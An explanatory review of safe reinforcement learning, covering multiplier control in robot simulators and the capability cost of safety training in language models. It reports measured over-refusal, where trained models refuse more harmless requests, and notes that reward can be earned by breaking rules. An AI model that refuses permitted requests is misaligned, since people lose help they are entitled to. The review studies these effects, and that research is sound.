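Safety Gymnasium is a public set of simulated tasks in which a robot receives a reward and a separate cost. It is modelled on Safety Gym, which OpenAI researchers released in 2019. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the typical navigation task. The robot earns a small reward for moving towards a goal and a much larger one for reaching it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Hazards lie at random around the arena, often on the way to the goal.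 Touching one adds to the cost but does not necessarily slow the robot down, so crossing a hazard can be a quicker way to the reward, even though it is against the rules.

The robots range from Point, which can only turn and move forward or backward, to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. Safety Gymnasium also has velocity tasks, in which a legged robot earns reward for moving forward quickly and incurs cost for breaking a speed limit.

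Researchers plot return and cost as separate curves. They can also train a robot without any constraint, as Stooke and colleagues did, to confirm that the limit conflicts with the task.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

The standard rule updates the multiplier after each batch of episodes:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J^C-d)\big)$$

where J^C is the average cost, d the cost limit and η a step size. Spoor and colleagues started the multiplier at 1 and set η to 0.035. Suppose that the limit is 25 and the latest batch has an average cost of 50. The excess is 25, so the multiplier rises by 0.035 × 25 = 0.875, to 1.875. Suppose also that the cost then falls from batch to batch as the heavier penalty takes effect:

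| Average cost | Excess over the limit | Multiplier, standard update | Multiplier with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 1.88 | 3.13 |
| 45 | 20 | 2.58 | 3.58 |
| 35 | 10 | 2.93 | 3.43 |
| 25 | 0 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| 15 | −10 | 2.58 | 2.08 |
| 10 | −15 | 2.05 | 1.30 |

Under the standard update, the multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost exceeds the limit. It therefore peaks just as the robot becomes safe, and the cost keeps falling well below the limit. The multiplier then shrinks, the task reward dominates, and the cost climbs again. The multiplier is at its lowest when the cost rises past the limit. Stooke and colleagues saw this pattern in training curves for Doggo, where the multiplier trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

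Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, explain the oscillation the same way and suggest a second possible cause. The robot's value estimates come mostly from experience outside the safe region or near its edge, so they may be unreliable once the policy is inside it.

Stooke and colleagues tried a wide range of step sizes on a Doggo task with a limit of 50. Larger step sizes shrank the oscillations and eventually eliminated them, but also lowered returns. With a step size of 0.1, an excess of 100 raises the multiplier by 10 in a single update, which gives the cost 91% of the weight in the next policy adjustment. In their runs, this step size made the multiplier swing between extremes, so the robot spent much of the time learning little about its task. A steadier multiplier let it work on the task at every update.

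### PID control and its successors

Engineers often use PID control (proportional, integral and derivative) to hold a quantity such as temperature at a target. Stooke and colleagues recognised the standard multiplier update as the integral part alone, since it adds up past excesses, and supplied the other two parts:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here Δ is the current excess, and I is the running total of excesses, which cannot go below zero. The last term, ∂, is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. Each of the three K values sets the strength of one term.

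The right-hand column of the table adds a proportional term with K_P = 0.05 to the standard update. The multiplier immediately jumps to 3.13, peaks while the cost is still 45, and is already falling when the cost reaches the limit. In a real run, the costs would also change because the robot would face a different penalty, but the example shows why this term damps the swings.

The derivative term acts even earlier. Suppose the cost falls to 10 and then rises to 18. That is still below the limit of 25, so the standard update lowers the multiplier by another 0.245. With K_D = 0.1, the derivative term adds 0.8, so the penalty increases before the robot exceeds the limit.

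Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term damped the oscillations on a difficult Doggo task at all four limits they tried, from 50 to 200. On another Doggo task, it produced combinations of high return and few violations that the standard update had not reached at any step size. This advantage disappeared when K_I was above about 0.1, because the integral term then dominated. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

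They also fixed the method's sensitivity to reward scale. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the right multiplier ten times larger, so a controller tuned for the old scale responds far too slowly. They rescaled the reward and cost learning signals so that both influence the policy equally when the multiplier is 1. Learning curves were then nearly identical for rewards that differed by a factor of 100.

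Spoor and colleagues adopted this rescaling, which affects how to read their results. A multiplier of 0.1 gives the cost 9% of the total weight, and a multiplier of 10 gives it 91%. The multiplier is not the fixed penalty per violation from the theory, because the rescaling changes during training.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to adjust the multiplier. The method sets a moving target that starts at the robot's current cost and falls gradually towards the limit. For a robot that starts at a steady cost of 60, with a limit of 25 and a tightening speed of 0.1, the target would be about 51 after 10 units of training time, 39 after 20 and 26 after 50. The method also continually estimates other influences on the cost, such as noise or changes in the policy,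 and corrects the multiplier for them. Written out in full, the rule is PID control around a moving target, with one of its settings chosen automatically.

On a task with a simulated racing car, PPO broke the limit during 81% of training with the standard update, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC. Average cost was 54, 49 and 30, respectively. The paper's headline reductions, 74% in the violation rate and 67% in average cost, are the best cases. In its main comparison of four learning algorithms on two tasks, violation rates with ADRC were still between 29% and 71%.

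Zhang and colleagues removed each component in turn. The violation rate was 33% for the full method, 65% without the moving target and 54% without the automatic setting, so both components contributed. The rate for PID was 79%. They describe the method as robust to its remaining settings because every value they tried beat PID. But changing one of those settings from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%, so a user would have to tune it.

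Most of these gains concern safety during training, which matters for a real robot that can break, but the trained policies improved too. On a swimming task, ADRC cut the final violation rate from 28% to 14% with PPO, at almost the same return as PID. With TRPO, it cut the rate from 38% to 12% and raised the return from 28.7 to 36.3.

### What a stricter limit costs

Spoor and colleagues set out to measure the Pareto frontier. They trained PPO on four navigation tasks with the Point robot and four velocity tasks, using 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 for each task. They then trained it at two cost limits per task in three ways: with a fixed multiplier chosen for that limit from the first experiment's results, with the standard update, and with PID. They ran every combination with ten seeds of 35 million steps each, which took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 hours of processor time. They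 averaged returns and costs over the last 5% of training.

Two of the navigation tasks gave very different results:

| Task and multiplier | Return at limit 10 | Actual cost | Return at limit 25 | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, fixed | 5.8 | 8.5 | 23.8 | 25.5 |
| PointGoal, standard update | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.8 | 25.5 |
| PointGoal, PID | 22.3 | 27.5 | 24.7 | 30.8 |
| PointCircle, fixed | 43.4 | 3.9 | 45.2 | 4.8 |
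| PointCircle, standard update | 42.4 | 9.6 | 41.8 | 19.9 |
| PointCircle, PID | 41.3 | 4.1 | 46.1 | 23.4 |

On PointGoal, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the robot's return by about three quarters with a fixed multiplier, and by nearly as much with the standard update. On PointCircle, the return with a fixed multiplier fell only from 45.2 to 43.4, but the cost barely changed either, which weakens the comparison. The multiplier meant for a limit of 25 produced a cost of only 4.8, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to smoothing in their estimate of the frontier. The PID runs are a fairer test because their cost fell from 23.4 to 4.1. Their return fell by about 10%, which is no larger than the variation between seeds.

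In the fixed-multiplier runs on PointGoal, return fell by 18 points and cost by 17 units between the two limits, so the slope of the frontier was just over 1. In the PointCircle runs with PID, return fell by about 5 points and cost by 19 units, a slope of about 0.25.

The slope can also change within a task. On PointCircle, the frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. On PointButton, where the robot must press buttons, the slope is roughly the same throughout. For Hopper, a one-legged jumper, the frontier is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. It is therefore hard to tell how demanding a cost limit of 25 is without measuring the frontier around it.

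On this evidence, tighter safety limits seem to reduce the return substantially on PointGoal, but Liu and colleagues found a much smaller loss on the same task with TD3, which learns from stored past experience while PPO uses only fresh data. With the standard multiplier update, lowering the cost limit from 25 to 5 reduced the return only from 23.5 to 22.7, and the actual costs were 24.1 and 4.1. Unless the two set-ups differ in some hidden way, most of the loss that Spoor and colleagues measured comes from PPO rather than the task. Their preliminary runs are consistent with this, since SAC, which also reuses past experience, produced frontiers of a different shape. A measured frontier shows what one training method achieved, and the best achievable frontier may be much better.

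### No update rule won everywhere

The eight tasks and two cost limits make 16 settings. Here, the best method is the one with the highest average return among those whose average cost met the limit. The standard update was best in seven settings, PID in six and a fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining setting, PointGoal with a limit of 25, no method met the limit. The best method often differed between the two limits. On PointButton, for example, only the standard update met the limit of 10, while PID was best at 25.

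Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the varying slope of the frontier. The controller settings probably matter too. They set PID's K_P and K_I to 0.0001 with no derivative term, while the standard update used a step size of 0.035. On PointGoal with a limit of 10, PID ended with a cost of 27.5. An excess of 17.5 adds 0.00175 to PID's integral term at each update, whereas the standard update would add 0.61 to its multiplier. A run has 1,750 batches of 20,000 steps, so with one update per batch the integral term would take the whole run to reach 3. The experiment therefore partly compared a fast controller with a slow one, and PID with larger gains might have kept to the limit. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one set of PID gains.

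The spread across seeds is a more serious problem for anyone who has to rely on a single run. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the standard update met a limit of 25 on average, with a mean cost of 22.3 and a standard deviation of 15.1. If the costs follow a bell curve, more than four runs in ten would have broken the limit. Fixed multipliers could be far worse. On the four-legged Ant at the same limit, the fixed multiplier gave an average return of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, while the standard update gave 3,387 with a standard deviation of 23. However, the standard update's Ant runs were consistently a little over the limit, with an average cost of 27.8.

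Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than they need, so that a run is less likely to violate the limit they do need. The frontier shows how much return this safety margin would lose. The loss would be small on the flat part of the PointCircle frontier, but with PPO on PointGoal it could be most of the return.

### When a penalty slows learning

These comparisons all concern the end of training. The evidence on learning speed is older. The clearest example is *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021), which trained PPO with and without a Lagrange multiplier on two tasks. The constraint had opposite effects on learning in the two tasks.

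In one task, HalfCheetah had to keep its speed cost under 152. A robot that moves at random has a cost of only 53. After 100,000 steps, the average return was 670 both with and without the constraint, because neither robot could yet run fast enough for the limit to matter. The final returns, after a million steps, were 1,437 with the constraint and 2,791 without it.

The other task was a car race with a cost limit of zero, meaning the car must never skid. A random driver has a cost of 159, so here the constraint applied from the first episode. The constrained car ended with no skids and a return of −3.2, worse than the random driver's 3.9. It violated the limit in about 101 episodes during the first 200,000 steps and in none during the next 800,000, so it had learned to avoid skidding but not to race. Better driving was possible, since another constrained method earned a return of 23.4 with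 an average cost of 0.8.

The update rule probably explains why the car got stuck. If a robot with a cost limit of 25 stops moving, its cost falls to zero and each update lowers the multiplier by 0.875 until moving is worthwhile again. With a limit of zero, the cost can never be below the limit, so the multiplier can never fall.

A fixed penalty can trap an untrained robot in the same way. Suppose the robot reaches its goal in 5% of attempts, for a reward of 1, and touches a hazard an average of 0.5 times per attempt. Standing still earns 0, so moving is worthwhile only if the penalty per contact is below 0.1. Once the robot reaches the goal in 90% of attempts and averages 0.2 contacts, moving is worthwhile at any penalty below 4.5. A penalty of 1 would work well for the trained robot, but the untrained one would learn to stand still and never learn to reach the goal.

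Ma and colleagues' method also had this problem when they fixed its penalty in advance. The method learns a model of the environment, plans with it, and adds the penalty to the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain. With a penalty scale of 10, the agents often failed to learn the task at all, and with a scale of 0 or 0.1 they broke the safety limits. Adjusting the scale during training, much as a multiplier is adjusted, worked better than any fixed value. With that adjustment, the method matched constrained PPO's million-step result on HalfCheetah in 100,000 steps. Most of that speed presumably comes from planning with a model, which needs far less experience, so the result is not evidence that penalties speed up learning.

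A penalty could speed up learning where the unsafe action also spoils the task, as is likely in assembly work with an industrial arm. In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) counted a collision whenever the contact force exceeded a set limit, and ended the episode at once. An arm that jams against a part is also failing to fit it, so the safety signal and the task reward encourage the same movements. Ending the episode also avoids spending more training steps on a failed attempt.

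Keeping a robot out of danger by force has a different drawback, because it never finds out what lies beyond. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, studied a system that hands control to a safe backup policy whenever the robot proposes a dangerous action. They proved that, apart from ordinary training error, the loss of return compared with the best policy is at most

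$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P$$

where γ is the discount factor and P the probability that the system would override the best policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the system would override the best policy 5% of the time, the loss is at most 10. If it would never do so, the protection costs nothing in the long run.

Recent results suggest that steadier control of the cost can help a robot learn. When the predicted cost is too high, the method of Liu and colleagues looks for a safer action near the one the robot chose and nudges the policy towards it. The weight on this nudge does not fall when the policy becomes safe, so the nudge still applies if the policy becomes unsafe again. On a two-legged walking task with a million steps and a cost limit of 25, SAC's return was 921 with the standard multiplier, 1,608 with PID and 2,831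 with the new method, whose average cost was only 1.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that a policy that stops crossing the safety boundary has more time to learn good behaviour within it. On PointButton, however, the new method lowered SAC's return from 32.6 to 29.4 while cutting the cost from 27 to 14.

### A sweep of multipliers without further training

A multiplier can also act on a policy after training has finished. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, published such an experiment in November 2026. In in-context reinforcement learning, a network with frozen parameters gets better at a new task by reading the record of its own attempts. Kwon and colleagues added a component that predicts the immediate cost of each action, and multiplied the action's probability by

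$$e^{-\lambda\hat c}$$

where ĉ is the predicted cost. This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with the trained network as the reference model.

Raising the penalty multiplier λ from 0.3 to 1,000 lowered the return in all five environments tested. Violations became rarer in a grid world and two velocity tasks, but in the two navigation tasks the violation rate went up and down as λ grew. A heavier penalty therefore sometimes led to both lower returns and more violations.

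This is consistent with the theory. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a given history, a larger multiplier never raises the predicted cost of the next action. But their predictor covers only the next step, and each action changes what the robot meets later. A robot that swerves around one hazard may drive into two others. In training, by contrast, the cost signal normally covers the whole episode, so the policy can learn to avoid such detours.

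The sweep also confirms that a good multiplier for one task is a poor guide to the next. The largest multiplier that kept at least 75% of the return was 1 in the grid world, 10 in two environments and 30 in the other two, even though the method had already put the costs on a common scale.

Even counting violations can mislead, because violations can become rarer but larger. When Kwon and colleagues let the multiplier adapt between episodes, the share of Ant episodes over budget fell from 21.0% to 18.4%, but the average excess in those episodes rose from 1.56 to 2.23.

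### Differences from language models

These robots give the multiplier far more information than a language model usually would. Spoor and colleagues use batches of 20 episodes, so a robot at a limit of 25 per episode accumulates about 500 units of cost between updates. An office agent at a limit of 0.01 payroll openings per episode would produce a violation in about one of every five such batches. Whatever the control rule, its multiplier would fall slightly after most batches and jump after the occasional batch with a violation. A simulator also measures contact and speed exactly, whereas a model that judges honesty or harmlessness can be wrong.

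Another difference is that most of these robots begin with random movements, so an early penalty can stop them from learning anything. A language model can already do much of its job before reinforcement learning begins, so it is less likely to get stuck in this way, although it could end up refusing every request, much as a robot can end up standing still.

Most of these policies are trained on one task and tested on the same kind of task. A robot trained only on PointGoal cannot do arithmetic or translation, so its return cannot show whether safety training damages abilities unrelated to the safety rule.

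## Language models: what safety training costs in other abilities

A language model can do arithmetic, translate and write code before safety training, so researchers can test these abilities before and after it. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a safety-training method for reasoning models, uses such tests to measure the safety tax, the loss in these abilities. Measured losses range from none to more than 30 points, so *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) is too strong in defining the tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause.

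### Two early measurements

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked a model's abilities throughout reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, to follow instructions. Then, in each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and the team used a reward model to choose the best answer to each prompt and trained the model on those answers. The reward covered both helpfulness and harmlessness.

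As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and for translation from French kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so the measured loss depends on when training stops. The experiment can't show whether training for helpfulness or for harmlessness caused the declines, because one reward covered both.

Lin and colleagues also trained the model with PPO, which was fragile. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward, a pattern they saw across more than 20 runs. Collapsing models suddenly refused to answer or left sentences unfinished.

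In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a much larger loss in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They mainly studied s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that other researchers had trained on worked solutions. Huang and colleagues trained it further on two versions of a dataset of 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. In the DirectRefusal version, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The SafeChain version has long reasoning before each response.

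| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

AIME24 and MATH500 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

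DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also reversed more than the entire gain from reasoning training. The one-line thought may have taught the model to cut its reasoning short on mathematics too, in which case the ability itself might have survived. Length is unlikely to explain the whole loss, though, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability.

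Another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, scored 8 points lower on GPQA after SafeChain training, while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. This result is harder to describe as a trade-off because safety did not improve.

All of this training was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given texts, and Huang and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. They also had no comparison model trained on 1,000 harmless examples, so their figures combine the effect of learning to refuse with the effect of any further training on text from a different source.

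### Why other abilities decline

Lin and colleagues regard the alignment tax as a form of forgetting, in which the new training changes parameters that the old abilities relied on. If so, rehearsing the old material should help, as it did when OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training. Lin and colleagues did the same, with up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. This protected reading comprehension better than common sense and translation. Even the largest mixture held only about 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the original training, so many abilities may have had little rehearsal.

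A more specific explanation is interference between gradients. Training tries to reduce a loss, which measures the model's error. The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast it would rise if each parameter increased a little, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If the steps that lower the safety loss also raise the loss on mathematics, each one does some damage to the model's mathematical ability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this interference as one of several causes, alongside poor data, badly calibrated refusals and the settings of the training procedure.

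The third explanation is off-policy training, in which a model learns from fixed answers rather than from answers it has just produced itself (on-policy training). Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that off-policy training makes a model imitate whole responses when only a few tokens matter for safety. They gave a small Qwen3 model 500 harmful requests and compared its token probabilities with and without a safety instruction. The differences were largest within the first ten tokens of the response and faded after about the thirtieth. Supervised fine-tuning weights every token equally, so it mostly trains the model to copy text that has little to do with the decision to refuse.

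This shows where the safety decision is made, but not that copying the other tokens causes the drop in mathematics performance. Off-policy text can't be the only cause, because the OpenLLaMA model learned from its own recent answers in every round and its scores still fell.

### Gradient projection in two dimensions

If interference causes part of the tax, removing the interfering part of each safety step should reduce the tax. Suppose a model has only two parameters. The gradient of its loss on ordinary tasks is g = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the gradient of its safety loss is s = (1, −2).

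With a step size of 0.1, an ordinary safety step changes the parameters by (−0.1, 0.2). The safety loss falls by about 0.5, and the task loss rises by about 0.1. Projection subtracts the part of s that lies along g:

$$\tilde{s}=s-(s\cdot g)\,g=(1,-2)+(0.6,\,0.8)=(1.6,\,-1.2)$$

The new direction is perpendicular to g, since 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 0. A step along it changes the parameters by (−0.16, 0.12), lowers the safety loss by about 0.4 and leaves the task loss unchanged. Avoiding damage to the task reduces the safety progress by a fifth. This fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients, the same kind of quantity as Young's tax rate.

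It has the same weakness, because squaring removes the sign. Suppose instead that s = (2, 1). An ordinary step would lower the safety loss by 0.5 and the task loss by 0.2. Projection turns s into (0.8, −0.6), which cuts the safety progress to 0.1 and eliminates the task improvement. Sun and colleagues' rule removes the overlap in both cases. Projecting only when the gradients conflict would avoid this problem.

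A real model has many abilities, so orthogonal gradient projection computes a gradient for each of several small sets of ordinary examples and removes any overlap with these from the safety gradient. This protects the abilities only for small steps, because the gradients change as the model's weights change. In some experiments, the method recomputed them every five steps.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect a layer's outputs instead of its losses. Suppose an artificial neuron has two input weights, and ordinary text always gives it inputs proportional to (0.6, 0.8). Changing the weights by (1, −2) would change its output on the input (0.6, 0.8) by −1. Changing them by (1.6, −1.2), or by any multiple of that, would leave the output unchanged. If a harmful request produces the input (1, 0), the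 (1.6, −1.2) change still shifts the output by 1.6, so the neuron can learn to respond differently to that request.

If every layer still produces the same outputs for ordinary text, the next layer receives the same inputs, so the whole model behaves as before on that text. But ordinary text uses nearly every direction at least slightly. Niu and colleagues therefore run 1,000 examples of general knowledge, mathematics and code through the model and allow changes only in directions that these examples barely use. This protection is approximate and may not extend to text unlike the examples.

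### How well projection works

Niu and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, using a safety classifier's verdicts as the reward and no KL penalty. For prompts, they used 40% of a public safety dataset. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer.

| Test | Llama3-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 7.5% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
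| Attack success, SORRY-Bench | 34.2% | 16.8% | 41.9% | 19.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 27.6 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| Instruction following (AlpacaEval) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

Apart from Llama's 2.9-point drop on AlpacaEval, the remaining losses are within a point. Differences that small are hard to interpret because, as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*, chance, prompt wording or test questions leaking into training can have effects at least as large. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Niu and colleagues report the spread over three runs, and for most abilities it supports the conclusion that little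 changed.

Some of the baselines did badly on both abilities and safety. For example, SafeRLHF, which maximises a reward subject to a safety constraint, cut Llama's MATH score from 27.6 to 13.2 and raised attack success on HarmBench from 7.5% to 41.3%. Another baseline, BFPO, which trains on a mixture of safety and general data, preserved abilities about as well as projection did, but left attack success on SORRY-Bench at 29.7% for Llama and 34.3% for Qwen.

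The most informative comparison is between three versions of GRPO. Without a KL penalty or projection, GRPO made the models much safer but significantly reduced their other abilities. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 prevented most of that loss, but also much of the safety gain. With projection, the models kept both the safety gain and their other abilities. The parameters changed more with projection than in the other two versions, which suggests that the direction of the change matters more than its size. However, none of the 14 benchmarks in the main results measures over-refusal, so some of the safety gain could come from refusing harmless requests.

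Sun and colleagues tested their version without reinforcement learning, using supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and the two in sequence. With the two in sequence, Qwen2.5-7B's score on StrongReject, a test of resisting harmful requests, rose from 44.8 to 95.5 without projection and to 97.1 with it. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, fell from 64.3 to 51.9 without projection but only to 64.0 with it. Llama3.1-8B's IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 without projection and to 57.7 with it, a loss of almost 10 points even with projection.

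Their main result is an average gain of 42.7% for Qwen with projection, against 34.0% without. This averages the relative changes on ten tests, so a small change on a low-scoring test can have a large effect. About 7.5 of the 8.8 points between the two figures come from SimpleQA, a quiz on which the model scored 0.5% without projection and 3.0% with it. The IFEval results are better evidence for the method, but the MMLU score was lower with projection (70.6) than without (72.1).

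The method is also fairly fast. Supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes on its own, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with 10,000 general examples mixed in.

### Training on the model's own answers

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to train the model, called the student, on its own answers, with a frozen copy of it as the teacher. The teacher is given the same request plus a hidden instruction, which encourages refusal if the request is harmful and helpfulness if it is not. At every token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so almost nothing changes where the two already agree.

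A student can't learn to be safer from a teacher that is no safer than it is, so the team wrote 30 candidate instructions and chose the one that most often turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. In tests with three models and three instructions, the instructions that did this more often always led to a less harmful student.

The main baseline, ThinkSafe, also trains the model on its own text. It prompts the model for refusals, keeps the safe ones, and uses them as a fixed dataset. The reasoning score below averages five tests of mathematics, science and programming, and the harm rate averages three tests.

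| Model | Reasoning before | ThinkSafe | On-policy | Harm before | ThinkSafe | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 | 65.9% | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 | 49.2% | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 | 27.3% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 73.3% | 42.0% | 32.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 54.8% | 10.0% | 8.8% |

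Safety training lowered average reasoning scores by 3.5 points with ThinkSafe and by 0.4 with the on-policy method. The on-policy average is this small because gains in programming offset losses in mathematics. On-policy training lowered the scores of all five models on both mathematics tests. The average loss on MATH500 was 3.7 points, and the smallest model lost 11.6.

The models also refused more harmless requests after training. Each model's average refusal rate across two tests rose from under 2% to between 4% and 12%. Four of the five still refused less often than their ThinkSafe versions.

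The on-policy method in this comparison uses fresh answers and also gives the student the teacher's full probabilities at each token, instead of a single text to copy. Fu and colleagues cite evidence from the ThinkSafe work that such detailed feedback teaches safety better than a GRPO-style reward for the whole answer. Measuring how much of the improvement comes from fresh answers would require giving the same detailed feedback on fixed ones.

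### Averaging the weights afterwards

A developer can also reduce the tax after training has finished. If θ₀ holds the parameters before alignment training and θ those after it, weight averaging uses

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

where α is between 0 and 1. In Lin and colleagues' tests, this gave a better balance between reward and forgetting than nearly every alternative, including early stopping, KL penalties and LoRA, which restricts training to a small set of added parameters.

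They improved it further by choosing a separate α for the lower, middle and upper layers. Averaging only the lower layers raised the reward and the ability scores, perhaps because both rely on the same basic features of language. With an average α of 0.2, which by their formula keeps a fifth of the change, the chat model Zephyr-7B's score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 on reading comprehension and from 36.6 to 37.2 on translation. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%.

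Young's geometry can't account for an improvement in both, because averaging there shrinks the safety gain and the capability loss by the same fraction, tracing a straight line underneath the curved frontier. Real networks seem to do better. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with fine-tuning followed by DPO, averaging kept 56% of Qwen's gain on StrongReject but only 31% of its loss on IFEval. For Llama, the figures were 62% and 22%. Still, losing around 40% of the safety gain is a serious drawback, and it shows that Zephyr's improvement in helpfulness without a trade-off doesn't extend to refusing harmful requests.

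### The reverse test: task training and safety

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, asked instead whether reinforcement learning on tasks damages safety. They studied verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is right.

Their theory assumes that a model first settles on a reasoning path, which then fixes its chances of success and of a safe answer. Let g be a path's probability of success, s its probability of being safe and β the KL coefficient. As in the earlier KL formula, the best policy reweights the paths by w = exp(g/β), and the average safety then changes by at most

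$$\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathrm{E}[w]}$$

where both the covariance and the average are taken under the original model. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. For example, suppose that a model uses two paths equally often and only one of them solves the problem. If both are safe 90% of the time, dropping the failing path changes nothing. If the successful path is safe 85% of the time and the failing one 95%, safety falls from 90% to 85%.

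Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound for when independence fails, but it can be too loose to be useful. If the original model solves half the problems and training leaves only the successful paths, the bound is 1, which would allow safety to fall from 100% to zero.

A bigger gap in the theory is that it treats each prompt separately. A reward for mathematics does not depend on how a model answers harmful requests, so the theory predicts that those answers will stay the same. But the same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so training on mathematics might still make the answers to harmful requests worse, and only experiments can rule this out.

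Cho and colleagues used 1,418 harmful prompts to compare several Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on mathematics or code. Reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). Two models that other groups had made by supervised fine-tuning had a rate 24.8 points higher than their starting model.

The average includes models that changed in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B began with few safeguards, and one of its trained versions reduced the rate of harmful answers on the largest set of prompts from 62.6% to 38.0%. On the same set, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase several times larger than the standard errors. Its rates on the four smaller sets barely changed.

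Even so, supervised fine-tuning did more harm to the same 32B model, raising its rate on the largest set to 27.5% in one case and 50.3% in the other. The second case is s1.1-32B, the model in Huang and colleagues' study. It was trained on different data and gained almost 23 points in reasoning, whereas Cho and colleagues describe their own runs as maintaining or modestly improving reasoning. A model that changes less has less opportunity to lose its safeguards, so a fair test would train the model both ways on the same problems until both versions reached the same score.

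*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 finished models and concluded that later training and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, may systematically weaken safety. Yet the three safest models were all reasoning models, so strong reasoning and strong safeguards can coexist. These results apply to tasks that a model can only do honestly, not to tasks where it can earn the reward by breaking rules.

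### Objective or training method?

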